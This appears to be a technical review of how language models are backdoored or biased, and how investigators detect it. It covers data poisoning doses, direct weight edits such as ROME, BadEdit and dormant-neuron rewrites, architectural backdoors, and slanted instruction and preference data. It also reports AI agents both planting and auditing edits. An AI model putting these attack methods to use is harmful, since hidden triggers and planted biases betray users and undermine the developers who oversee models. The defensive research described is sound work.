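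Testing the base model can be misleading too, because a backdoor can be much harder to see before fine-tuning. Right after pretraining, the file paths triggered the payload on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the largest models, and on only 1.3% in one run. After clean fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations.

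#### Statements worked better than demonstrations

Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned text in two forms. Demonstrations were imitation transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Statements described the link between trigger and payload as fact, in ordinary technical prose. In the largest models, statements produced the 92.7% and 10.5% in the table, while demonstrations produced 3.2% and 0.0%.

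The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a statement teaches something more like a belief, which clean training does not correct. This is plausible, but the experiment compares only the results and does not look inside the models. Whether or not the explanation is right, the statements are harder to filter out of training data. A filter can find imitation transcripts by searching for the markers that separate speakers in a chat, but ordinary prose has no such markers.

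### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked equally well at every model size, while Hu and colleagues found that success rose steeply with size. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in two ways. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data, whereas Hu and colleagues gave every model in their main experiment the same 100 billion tokens, so only model size changed. Hu and colleagues also measured success after clean post-training, rather than straight after pretraining as Souly and colleagues did. A larger model may learn from the poison as well as a smaller one does but keep more of what it learned through the later stages of training.

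The results for small doses are harder to reconcile. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the payload, at any of the three sizes. But their documents were much shorter, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. A fairer comparison is their run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In that run, the rare string worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. These figures are very uncertain, because they come from a single training run and another run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse. Still, they suggest that planting an action that has to survive post-training takes far more poison than making a base model produce gibberish.

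Planted effects can also be less durable in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another. Clean fine-tuning removed more of this preference in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million weights, but less than 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion. This bias had no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning data probably includes comparisons and recommendations more often than a particular file path. Nobody has shown which pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

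### Tracing where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who handled it. A hash, a short code computed from a file, lets an investigator check that a dataset matches the version its publisher released. If it doesn't, comparing the two copies shows what someone added, changed or removed. Fendley and colleagues point out that attackers could also poison a dataset by deleting examples, a method few researchers have studied. Comparing the copies would reveal these deletions, which a search for suspicious documents would miss.

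A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the file after its publisher computed the hash. If a page was already poisoned when a crawler collected it, the hash covers the poison too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, similarly concludes that signatures, dataset descriptions and other records improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

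For web text, the question is how much an outsider could get into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated this for public comments, which let anyone add text to a page they don't own. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of the 181,857 sampled pages had a comment section. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that Olmo 3's developers used. An attempt to plant a comment on a random page would therefore have about a 0.13% chance of getting a document into the corpus. Getting 250 documents in would take roughly 190,000 attempts, and getting half a million in, the number used in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, would take nearly 400 million.

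Automated commenting could reach the first number, but the second looks much harder to reach. Graf and colleagues simulated the insertions instead of posting on real sites, so they may have overestimated how many sites would accept them. They also used only one developer's filters. However, an attacker could do better than choosing pages at random by selecting them carefully or running their own websites. Graf and colleagues also found that text in automated advertisements did not reach the corpus, because the crawler saved pages before the advertisements loaded.

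Graf and colleagues propose filtering training data by provenance. A developer could strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what users have added. These checks have the advantage of working without the developer having to recognise the poison, but they lose some useful text and offer no protection against an attacker who publishes on their own site.

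### Filtering out unusual text

Developers already filter their training data, but mostly for quality. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of documents with planted comments survived the filters, compared with 7.2% of documents with the original comments, a difference the researchers judged insignificant. The filters removed most of the poisoned documents only because they removed most documents of any kind. They score a whole page at a time, so one short comment barely changes the score.

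A filter can instead look for individual words that do not belong. According to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), ONION, a well-known filter of this sort, deletes each word in turn and measures the perplexity of what remains. If deleting a word makes the text much less surprising, ONION removes it as a possible trigger. Its designers meant it for text that a model receives in use, but the principle applies equally to training data.

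ONION relies on triggers being short and unnatural. It may catch a nonsense word in the middle of a sentence, but it is unlikely to catch an ordinary file path in a technical document, because deleting the path would not make the document more natural. Source code, names and foreign words can also be surprising, so a strict threshold would remove a lot of good text.

Another approach is to measure how each training example affects the model. NIST describes a method called Region of Non-Interest, which excludes an example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This suits attacks that make a model worse at everything. But a backdoor is meant to leave accuracy unchanged on inputs without the trigger, so its examples would pass the test. Retraining a large language model to test each document would also be prohibitively expensive.

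Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, and this can remove poison by accident. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting eliminated the less natural kinds, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies remained. A rewriter is supposed to preserve what a document claims, so poison that is itself a claim will often remain. The same may be true of Hu and colleagues' statements, though neither team tested this.

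The share of poisoned documents a filter must catch depends on how many the attacker can supply. Hu and colleagues say that a filter needs near-perfect recall, meaning that it catches almost all of them. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor, so a filter that caught 60% of a 250-document attack would leave 100 and might stop the attack. Against 25,000 documents, the same filter would leave 10,000, and it would have to catch 99.6% to leave only 100.

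A developer who only wants a clean dataset can delete everything a filter flags and lose little, but an investigator who wants evidence has to work out which of the flagged documents matter. Suppose a filter wrongly flags only one clean document in a thousand. In a corpus of 100 million documents containing 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 100,000 clean documents, and the investigator would have to read about 400 of them for every poisoned one.

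### Looking for clusters inside a trained model

Poisoned examples that look normal as text may still stand out in a model's internal vectors. To look for them, a defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the vector it produces for each training example. In an image classifier, examples with the same label usually produce similar vectors. But if half the pictures labelled "speed limit" are real speed-limit signs and the rest are stop signs with a sticker, the model reaches the same label for two different reasons, and the vectors may form two groups.

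Activation clustering looks for these groups directly. For each label, a program divides the vectors into clusters, and the defender inspects any that are small and well separated.

Spectral signatures use a score for each example. Let $h_i$ be the vector for example $i$ and $\bar h$ the average vector for its label. The program finds the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most, and computes

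$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, which lie farthest from the average in that direction. This works if the poison is the largest source of variation among the vectors.

Whether it does depends on how much poison there is. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and the poison shifts their average vector by a distance $d$, it adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ in that direction. For the poison to dominate, this has to exceed the largest natural variance, $\lambda$, so that

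$$d > \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the shift has to be about 4.6 times the natural spread, $\sqrt{\lambda}$. At 0.00016%, the poisoned share of training tokens for Souly and colleagues' largest model, it would have to be about 790 times the spread. This calculation is simplified, but it shows why a method that works on a small image dataset may not find a few hundred documents in a web corpus. NIST likewise notes that data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data.

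NIST cites research in which activation clustering and spectral signatures both failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Most of these detection methods also come from image classification and are harder to apply to pretraining documents, which have no labels to group them by. These documents vary in subject, language and style, so a small cluster of outliers usually just reflects an uncommon subject.

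A defender can also limit the damage without finding the poisoned data. NIST describes methods that split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned document can affect only one model, so the vote is provably safe if the winning margin is large enough. But a developer would need more than 500 models, each trained on less than 1/500 of the data, to be certain of outvoting 250 poisoned documents. That may be practical for a small classifier, but it is infeasible for a large language model.

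### Tracing back from an incident

The search becomes much easier after a backdoor has been triggered, because the investigator has an example of the trigger and the payload. If the payload contains a web address, a text search of the corpus may find every document that mentions it. This takes little effort and should come before more sophisticated methods.

When a text search finds nothing, the investigator can ask which training examples caused the bad output. NIST calls this poison forensics. The investigator groups the training examples by their effect on the weights, estimates how the model would behave without each group, and discards groups that had nothing to do with the incident until only the likely causes remain. Influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction, serve a similar purpose. (NIST mentions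 them because attackers have used them to design poison.)

Tracing an incident back to the documents that planted the backdoor requires the training data, which the user of a downloaded model rarely has. Someone must also notice the incident and keep the input that caused it. Finding the documents does not identify the attacker, who may have posted them through an anonymous account years earlier.

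### Poison that no single example reveals

All of these checks look for bad examples or groups of them, but some attacks have none. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) introduces one such attack, the inductive backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, the model memorises a trigger and a payload that appear in the training data. In an inductive backdoor, neither appears in the training data, and the model infers both from what it has already learned.

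In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the goals of the friendly robot in the later *Terminator* films. The examples described only good behaviour, but when a prompt set the date to the year of the first film, in which the same character is a killer, the model adopted the killer's goals. It had learned to play the character, and its general knowledge included the character's goals in the first film. In a related experiment, a model trained on 90 harmless personal details, none of which identified anyone on its own, took on the persona of Adolf Hitler.

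Each example in these datasets is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The investigator has to consider what the examples have in common and what else a model might infer from them. A person or another language model could do this for a small fine-tuning set with one obvious theme, but it would be much harder if the examples were scattered through a large and varied dataset. These demonstrations were small and controlled, and it is not clear how precisely an attacker could steer what a model infers.

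Bouaziz and colleagues used an optimisation method to craft training text that taught a model a response to a secret prompt, although the prompt appeared nowhere in the data. Searching the data for that prompt would find nothing. Souly and colleagues, who cite this work, note that defenders therefore cannot rely on data filtering alone to rule out a backdoor.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

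People have poisoned live systems, though the best-known cases are fairly crude. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users bombarded it with abusive messages, it began to produce abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the worst output came from a feature that repeated what users typed rather than from learning. The attack had no hidden trigger, and everyone could see its effects.

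Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that attackers had made at least four large attempts to skew the filter over the preceding winter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. This is changed-label poisoning, carried out through an ordinary button in the product.

The third case involved VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files and antivirus companies collect samples. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates it to 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples all had the same compile time, and the researchers found that someone had used a program to generate many variants of one file.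 Some variants could not run but were still classified as ransomware. The clues were the burst of submissions and the shared compile time, both facts about provenance, and examining the files one at a time would probably have missed the pattern.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a widely used language model by poisoning its training data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful backdoor would not show up in benchmarks, most developers do not publish their training data, and a company that found a backdoor might not announce it.

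Recent work on coding agents suggests that fine-tuning data deserves as much attention as web text. Developers often train these agents on recordings of a stronger model at work, including the commands it ran, and may get these recordings from someone else. In *Trained to betray*, a report from Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Hu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning data is clean, which may not hold for anyone who downloads it.

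*Kerkoporta* (2026) studies the same danger in models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The training data included about 15,000 coding tasks, and the tests used Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that connect a model to a user's files and terminal. One payload deletes the user's working files, another sends a record of every command to the attacker, and a third gives the attacker remote access to the machine.

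A developer can check a dataset of this size more thoroughly than a web corpus. A script can extract every command from the recordings and list the addresses the commands contact and the files they delete. A person can then review anything the task does not explain. The script would miss a payload that the recordings never show directly, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands again when the agent is in use, by running it in an isolated environment with few permissions and requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

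## Checking a model's weights for direct edits

Anyone with a model checkpoint can edit its weights directly, sometimes within minutes. A search of the training data can't find such an edit, because it leaves no poisoned document behind. An investigator then has only the checkpoint file, some record of where it came from and perhaps an earlier copy to compare it with.

### Rewriting one fact

Researchers first edited weights this way to study how models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a research tool called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats part of a feed-forward layer as a store of associations, in which a matrix $W$ turns one vector, the key $k$, into another, the value $v$:

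$$Wk = v$$

The key is the pattern of neuron activations that a subject such as the Eiffel Tower produces. The value is what the layer then adds to the running vector, and it pushes the model towards "Paris".

To change the association, ROME works out a value $v_*$ that would lead the model to a different answer. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, it then adds a matrix $\Delta$ so that $(W+\Delta)k_* \approx v_*$, where $k_*$ is the subject's key. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column $u$ and a single row $q^\top$. Its effect on any key is

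$$\Delta k = (q \cdot k)\,u$$

The edit always adds the same vector $u$, scaled by how closely the key aligns with $q$. If $q$ aligns with the key for the Eiffel Tower and hardly at all with other keys, the model will place the tower in Rome and still give the correct location for the Colosseum.

ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. An investigator who suspects that a fact was edited can try asking about it in reverse, in case the attacker changed only one direction.

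In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin showed how someone could misuse the method. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public hub for models, under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page included notices that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it did not disclose the edit. Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin made the experiment public.

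The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests how models classify hateful language, which a false claim about the Moon would be unlikely to affect. The result shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere, not that it could go undetected by a test of historical facts. Huynh and Hardouin's company was about to release a tool for proving where models come from, so it had an interest in the problem looking serious.

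### From facts to triggers

A backdoor is harder to plant with a single edit than a false fact, which misleads only people who ask about it. The backdoor has to work whenever the trigger appears, whatever the rest of the text is about, but the key at the trigger's position depends on the words around it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, got around this by using several keys for one trigger, each from a different sentence. At the same time, they edited the same sentences without the trigger to preserve the correct answers. The attack needed only 15 examples and altered 2% to 3% of the weights. It took two minutes on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and a little over six on GPT-J.

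On a task that asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the trigger made both models answer "negative" every time. Without the trigger, their accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15 examples did much worse. In GPT2-XL, the resulting trigger worked 74% of the time, and fine-tuning cut the score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter.

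The backdoors also persisted through further training. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the task's full clean training set, the attack success rate was still 100% for GPT2-XL and 89% for GPT-J. For a more open-ended payload, speaking negatively about any topic, the rate fell from about 96% to between 82% and 84% after general instruction training. These models are old and small by current standards, and most of the payloads were a single fixed answer.

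### Putting idle neurons to work

Zeng and colleagues' attack, which they call Lazarus, changes far less of the model and produces commands that an agent will run. It exploits the activation $a_n(h)$, which sets how strongly a feed-forward neuron adds its outgoing weights to the running vector. In most current models, the activation is a product of two terms:

$$a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h), \qquad \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

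Here $h$ is the running vector after rescaling, and $g_n$ and $u_n$ are two sets of incoming weights. The first term works as a gate. If $g_n \cdot h$ is 10, the gate's output is almost exactly 10. If it is −10, the output is about −0.0005, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if silencing it, by forcing its gate to zero, hardly changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text. They measure the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. If the average divergence after silencing a group of neurons is at most $\kappa$, the average shift in probability is at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. In two of the three models they studied, they could silence 128 neurons in the last feed-forward layer and keep the divergence below 0.001, which limits the average shift to about 2.2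 percentage points.

The attacker rewrites a few of these neurons, roughly one for each token of the payload. Each new gate opens only when the trigger is present and the model has reached the right point in the payload, and the neuron then pushes hard towards the next token. Ordinary behaviour barely changes, because the old neurons did little and the new ones stay shut on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues proved that the average shift is at most

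$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a limit on what the new neurons add, which the attacker can make as small as they like. The proof covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker took into account, and it assumes that a flat boundary can separate triggered running vectors from the rest.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar pattern in federated learning, where many participants train one model by sending in weight updates. A backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in the weights the model uses least.

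The table gives Zeng and colleagues' results for two models. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons in the layer they edited.

| Model | Neurons rewritten | Examples used | Attack success rate | Untriggered sessions with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None observed |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None observed |
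| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None observed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None observed |

The researchers got these figures by supplying the earlier tokens of the payload in recorded sessions and checking whether the model predicted the next one. When they let the edited Nemotron model generate text freely, the attack success rate was still about 99%, but with one type of trigger the payload also appeared in 0.14% of untriggered sessions, or about three in 2,169. An agent that ran thousands of sessions might therefore reveal the backdoor by accident.

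A benchmark probably wouldn't reveal a direct edit to a model's weights. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen model completed 46.6% and two edited versions each completed 42.1%. The difference is four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, so chance could easily explain it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents edit models that read images, for less than $30 per model. A nearly invisible pattern in an image then triggered the payload 78% to 100% of the time, but an auditing agent flagged every edited model with no false alarms.

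### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the code that defines the model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gave an image classifier an extra connection that carried the original picture past the early layers to a later one. A few standard operations on that connection produced a large number when the picture contained a small checkerboard and a number near zero otherwise. The large number overwhelmed the later layer and ruined the classification.

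These operations have no trained weights, so retraining does not remove them. The researchers retrained several backdoored classifiers from scratch on a different set of pictures. The trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing when the backdoor was in the architecture, but it no longer had any effect when the backdoor had been in the weights.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their trigger made the network fail but did not steer it to a chosen answer. An attacker cannot easily steer the answer without knowing what weights the victim will train. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no mainstream benchmark includes labelled examples of such backdoors, so nobody knows how well detectors find them in general. Vassilev and colleagues add that defending against a supplier who controls the training code remains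 hard, partly because the randomness in training makes the code difficult to verify.

For a well-known architecture, though, an investigator can simply load the weights into a trusted implementation instead of the supplier's code, which removes any backdoor in that code. If the model needs its own code, someone has to read it and look into any connection that skips most of the network, because the backdoor needs a route from the raw input to the output that does not depend on the trained weights. An extra connection would be much harder to spot in some architectures designed by automated search, which have complicated connections throughout.

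### Source and hash

The easiest check on a model's weights is to establish who published the checkpoint and whether the file is the one they released. An investigator should start from the developer's own website, because a search on a model hub may lead to a lookalike account such as the one in PoisonGPT. The file's hash can then be compared with the published one, as with a dataset. A high download count doesn't replace these checks because, as Zeng and colleagues warn, popularity is not evidence of safety.

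A developer can also publish a signed manifest that records the model's origin, earlier versions and later training. Anyone can then verify who signed it and whether the model file has changed since. But if an employee edits the weights before the developer signs the manifest, the signature will still be valid. Outsiders can't confirm the weights by repeating the training either. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software would produce different weights, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much.

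Security scanners for model files can find some kinds of ordinary software vulnerability, but they do not fill this gap, because an edited weight is just another number. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating any model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the application so that a bad output can do little harm.

### Comparison with a declared base

The hash of a compressed or further-trained copy will not match the original's. If the supplier says which base model the copy came from, the investigator can subtract one set of weights from the other:

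$$D = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, $D$ should be zero everywhere. Further training and compression change weights broadly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few vectors by a lot. Each neuron has three weight vectors, so in the Nemotron model the only changes would be to 21 vectors in one layer.

For fact edits, the rank of $D$ can indicate how many facts were changed. Each ROME edit adds a matrix of rank one to the weights. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that, for a related method that edits many facts at once, the rank of $D$ generally equals the number of edited facts. It also tests a list of possible subjects against $D$ to infer which ones the editor changed.

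Compressing a model changes nearly every weight through rounding, so an investigator checking a compressed copy can first compress the official release with the same tool and settings, then compare the two. A developer worried about insiders can compare the version awaiting release with the last checkpoint from the training run.

Comparison works well against small direct edits but less well against other attacks. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples to plant a backdoor changes many weights, as legitimate fine-tuning does, so $D$ may look much the same in both cases. If the base model already contains the backdoor, it will not appear in $D$. Developers can also use the same editing methods to correct an outdated fact, so an investigator who finds a narrow change still has to determine what it does.

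### Scanning without a base

Some suppliers do not name a base model, or name one that nobody can obtain. The investigator then has to look for signs of editing in the suspect model alone.

A rank-one edit may leave a sign in the weights, because it shifts every row of the matrix along the same direction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examines how this affects the similarity between rows, and uses the rank-one property to identify the edited layer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) instead trains classifiers on a model's internal vectors and output probabilities. The classifiers reliably detected edits in tests with two models and four editing methods, but they need a particular fact to check, so they are more useful after a model has given a suspicious answer. The paper left to later work the question of whether a model had been edited at all.

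An AI agent built a detector that looks for dormant-neuron edits in the last feed-forward layer. Three of its five measurements are based on how the attack works. They check whether a neuron's two sets of incoming weights point the same way, whether its outgoing weights point towards one particular token, and whether those outgoing weights are unusually large. The other two compare the sizes of each neuron's weight vectors with those of its neighbours. Large weights are suspicious because a neuron needs them to override the rest of the model.

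Zeng and colleagues fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others. It caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of the 31 unedited ones (9.7%). The best single measurement caught 77.1% at the same false-positive rate, so combining measurements helped.

The test was fairly easy. Every edited checkpoint was a variant of one of three base models and was made with the same attack, so the detector had already seen checkpoints similar to all those it had to find. The result is therefore little evidence of how well it would detect other kinds of edit. BadEdit, for example, changes middle layers, which this detector does not examine.

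Zeng and colleagues also asked two general-purpose models to audit all 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, one at a time and with no reference model. Each auditor could inspect the weights and run the checkpoint for up to two hours.

| Auditor | Edited checkpoints called edited | Edited checkpoints called clean | Clean checkpoints called edited | Clean checkpoints called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
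| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision. GPT-6 Astra's accusations were nearly always right, but it never cleared a model. Claude Opus 5.5 did clear models, including 47 of the edited ones. An investigator could take an accusation from either auditor seriously, but should put little weight on Opus 5.5 clearing a model.

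### How often a flag is right

A false-positive rate of 9.7% may sound tolerable, but most checkpoints on a public hub are presumably unedited. Let $r$ be the share that someone has edited, $t$ the share of edited checkpoints that the detector catches and $f$ its false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged checkpoint is really edited is

$$P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{t\,r}{t\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

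Suppose, for illustration, that one checkpoint in 1,000 is edited. Among 100,000 checkpoints, 100 are edited, and the detector flags about 91 of them. It also flags about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 0.9% of the flagged checkpoints are edited, so a hub that removed every flagged checkpoint would delete more than 100 clean ones for each edited one.

The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on three errors in 31 checkpoints. The true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 26%. Even at 2%, fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, about 7% of flags would be correct, although its false-positive rate is based on a single error.

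The same detector is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect an edit. If other evidence puts the chance of an edit at 50%, a flag raises it to about 90%. In the hub example, a pass lowers the chance of this kind of edit from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

Many false alarms probably come from neurons that are odd for natural reasons. In an early trial, an auditing model examined an untouched checkpoint and mistook an attention sink, a large activation that develops in ordinary training, for tampering. An investigator can settle such a case by comparing the flagged neuron with the same neuron in the official release of the declared base model. If the weights match, whoever made the copy did not put the neuron there. If the neuron is ordinary in the base but extreme in the copy, the investigator can ask the supplier to explain that specific change. The investigator can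 disable the neuron while waiting for an answer, but would need to test separately whether that fixes the model.

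## Testing a model for an induced bias

If someone has planted a bias in a model by fine-tuning it on slanted examples, an investigator can look for the bias by questioning the model and measuring how it answers. Comparing weights may not reveal it.

These measurements can show that a model is biased, but not whether anyone intended the bias. An induced bias differs from an accidental one only in how it arose. For example, a model trained on reviews planted by a competitor would be identical to one trained on the same reviews written by angry customers.

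A narrow slant is a weak reason to suspect manipulation. A model that criticises one airline but none of its competitors may have learned to do so from planted text, or from news reports about a real crash.

### Slanted instruction data

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted biases through supervised fine-tuning. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, such as describing Joe Biden negatively. After training, the model should behave as though the instruction followed every question on that topic:

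$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \text{ is about the topic} \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, $p$ is the instruction and $\oplus$ means joining the two. Yan and colleagues call $p$ a virtual prompt because it never appears in the input. They call the attack a backdoor but acknowledge that "targeted poisoning" is more exact. When the slant concerns the topic itself, as it does here, the result is an induced bias.

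The researchers replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open assistant with 7 billion weights. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary question about a chosen topic with a slanted answer. They then used ChatGPT to judge the tone of the model's answers to 200 new questions on each topic.

| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers after negative poisoning | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers after positive poisoning |
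|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% | 73.0% |

Far fewer poisoned examples also biased the model. With 52 examples, 40% of its answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Poisoning also had a stronger effect than prompting. When the researchers added the instruction to the clean model's prompts, only 11% of its answers about Biden were negative.

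The poisoning barely lowered the quality of answers to general questions, from 5.1 to 5.0 on a ten-point scale. Scores for answers about Biden dropped from 7.3 to 5.3, so a quality test would reveal the problem only if it included the right topic. The slanted training examples were easier to spot because their answers seem to follow an instruction that isn't in the question. A filter that rated how well each answer suited its question removed most of them in most settings.

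### Slanted preference data

An attacker can also induce a bias through the comparisons that developers collect for preference tuning. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons in which the winning response mentioned a chosen organisation or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. They used the data to train a reward model, which scores responses during later training.

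In one dataset, 4.6% of the comparisons were poisoned. In 95.2% of cases, the reward model trained on it preferred a response with a favourable mention to the one people had originally preferred, compared with 30.5% for a clean reward model. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 71.8%, so a developer would not have detected the poisoning by checking accuracy.

The researchers then had a language model write 32 responses to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, one round of this training doubled how often the model produced the mentions the attacker wanted. The prompts did not have to be about the organisation, so a test that asks only about Coca Cola would miss how often the model brings it up unasked.

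### Poisoning aimed at one group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that make a classifier fail on one group without affecting its other results. The basic attack adds mislabelled examples from that group to the training data. For a classifier trained on 7,000 face photographs, 29 poisoned photographs raised the error rate in the worst-affected group by 50 percentage points. In an income-prediction task, accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

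Data checks helped little. In one test, activation clustering found all the poisoned photographs but removed 25.7% of the data in the process. The extra errors in the targeted group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 percentage points.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no automatic defence can reliably stop such an attack. They assume that the $n$ training examples come from $k$ separate groups and that the classifier decides how to label each group from that group's examples alone. An attacker then needs at most $n/k$ poisoned examples to change the result more than half the time. The smallest group has no more than $n/k$ genuine examples, so the attacker can add an equal number of false ones, and nothing in the data shows which are genuine.

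If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, fewer than $2\alpha n$ poisoned examples are enough, with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-\alpha n/2}$$

For a group that makes up 0.1% of 100,000 examples, that is fewer than 200 examples, and success is practically certain.

The theorem applies to classifiers with two labels, and real models may not treat each group separately. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero. The theorem also does not cover defences that involve people. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a carefully labelled set of test examples, which can work if its makers know which groups to include.

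#### Bias against a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tried to bias chatbots against speakers of African American English. They paired prompts in that dialect with toxic answers based on ten racial stereotypes, and mixed between 4 and 200 of these pairs into ordinary fine-tuning data. They then gave the models the same prompts in African American English and in standard American English. The table gives toxicity scores from an automatic classifier for two versions of Llama 3.2, a family of open models from Meta.

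| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | 1 billion weights, African American English | 1 billion weights, standard English | 3 billion weights, African American English | 3 billion weights, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| About 4,000 | 40 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
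| 15,000 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
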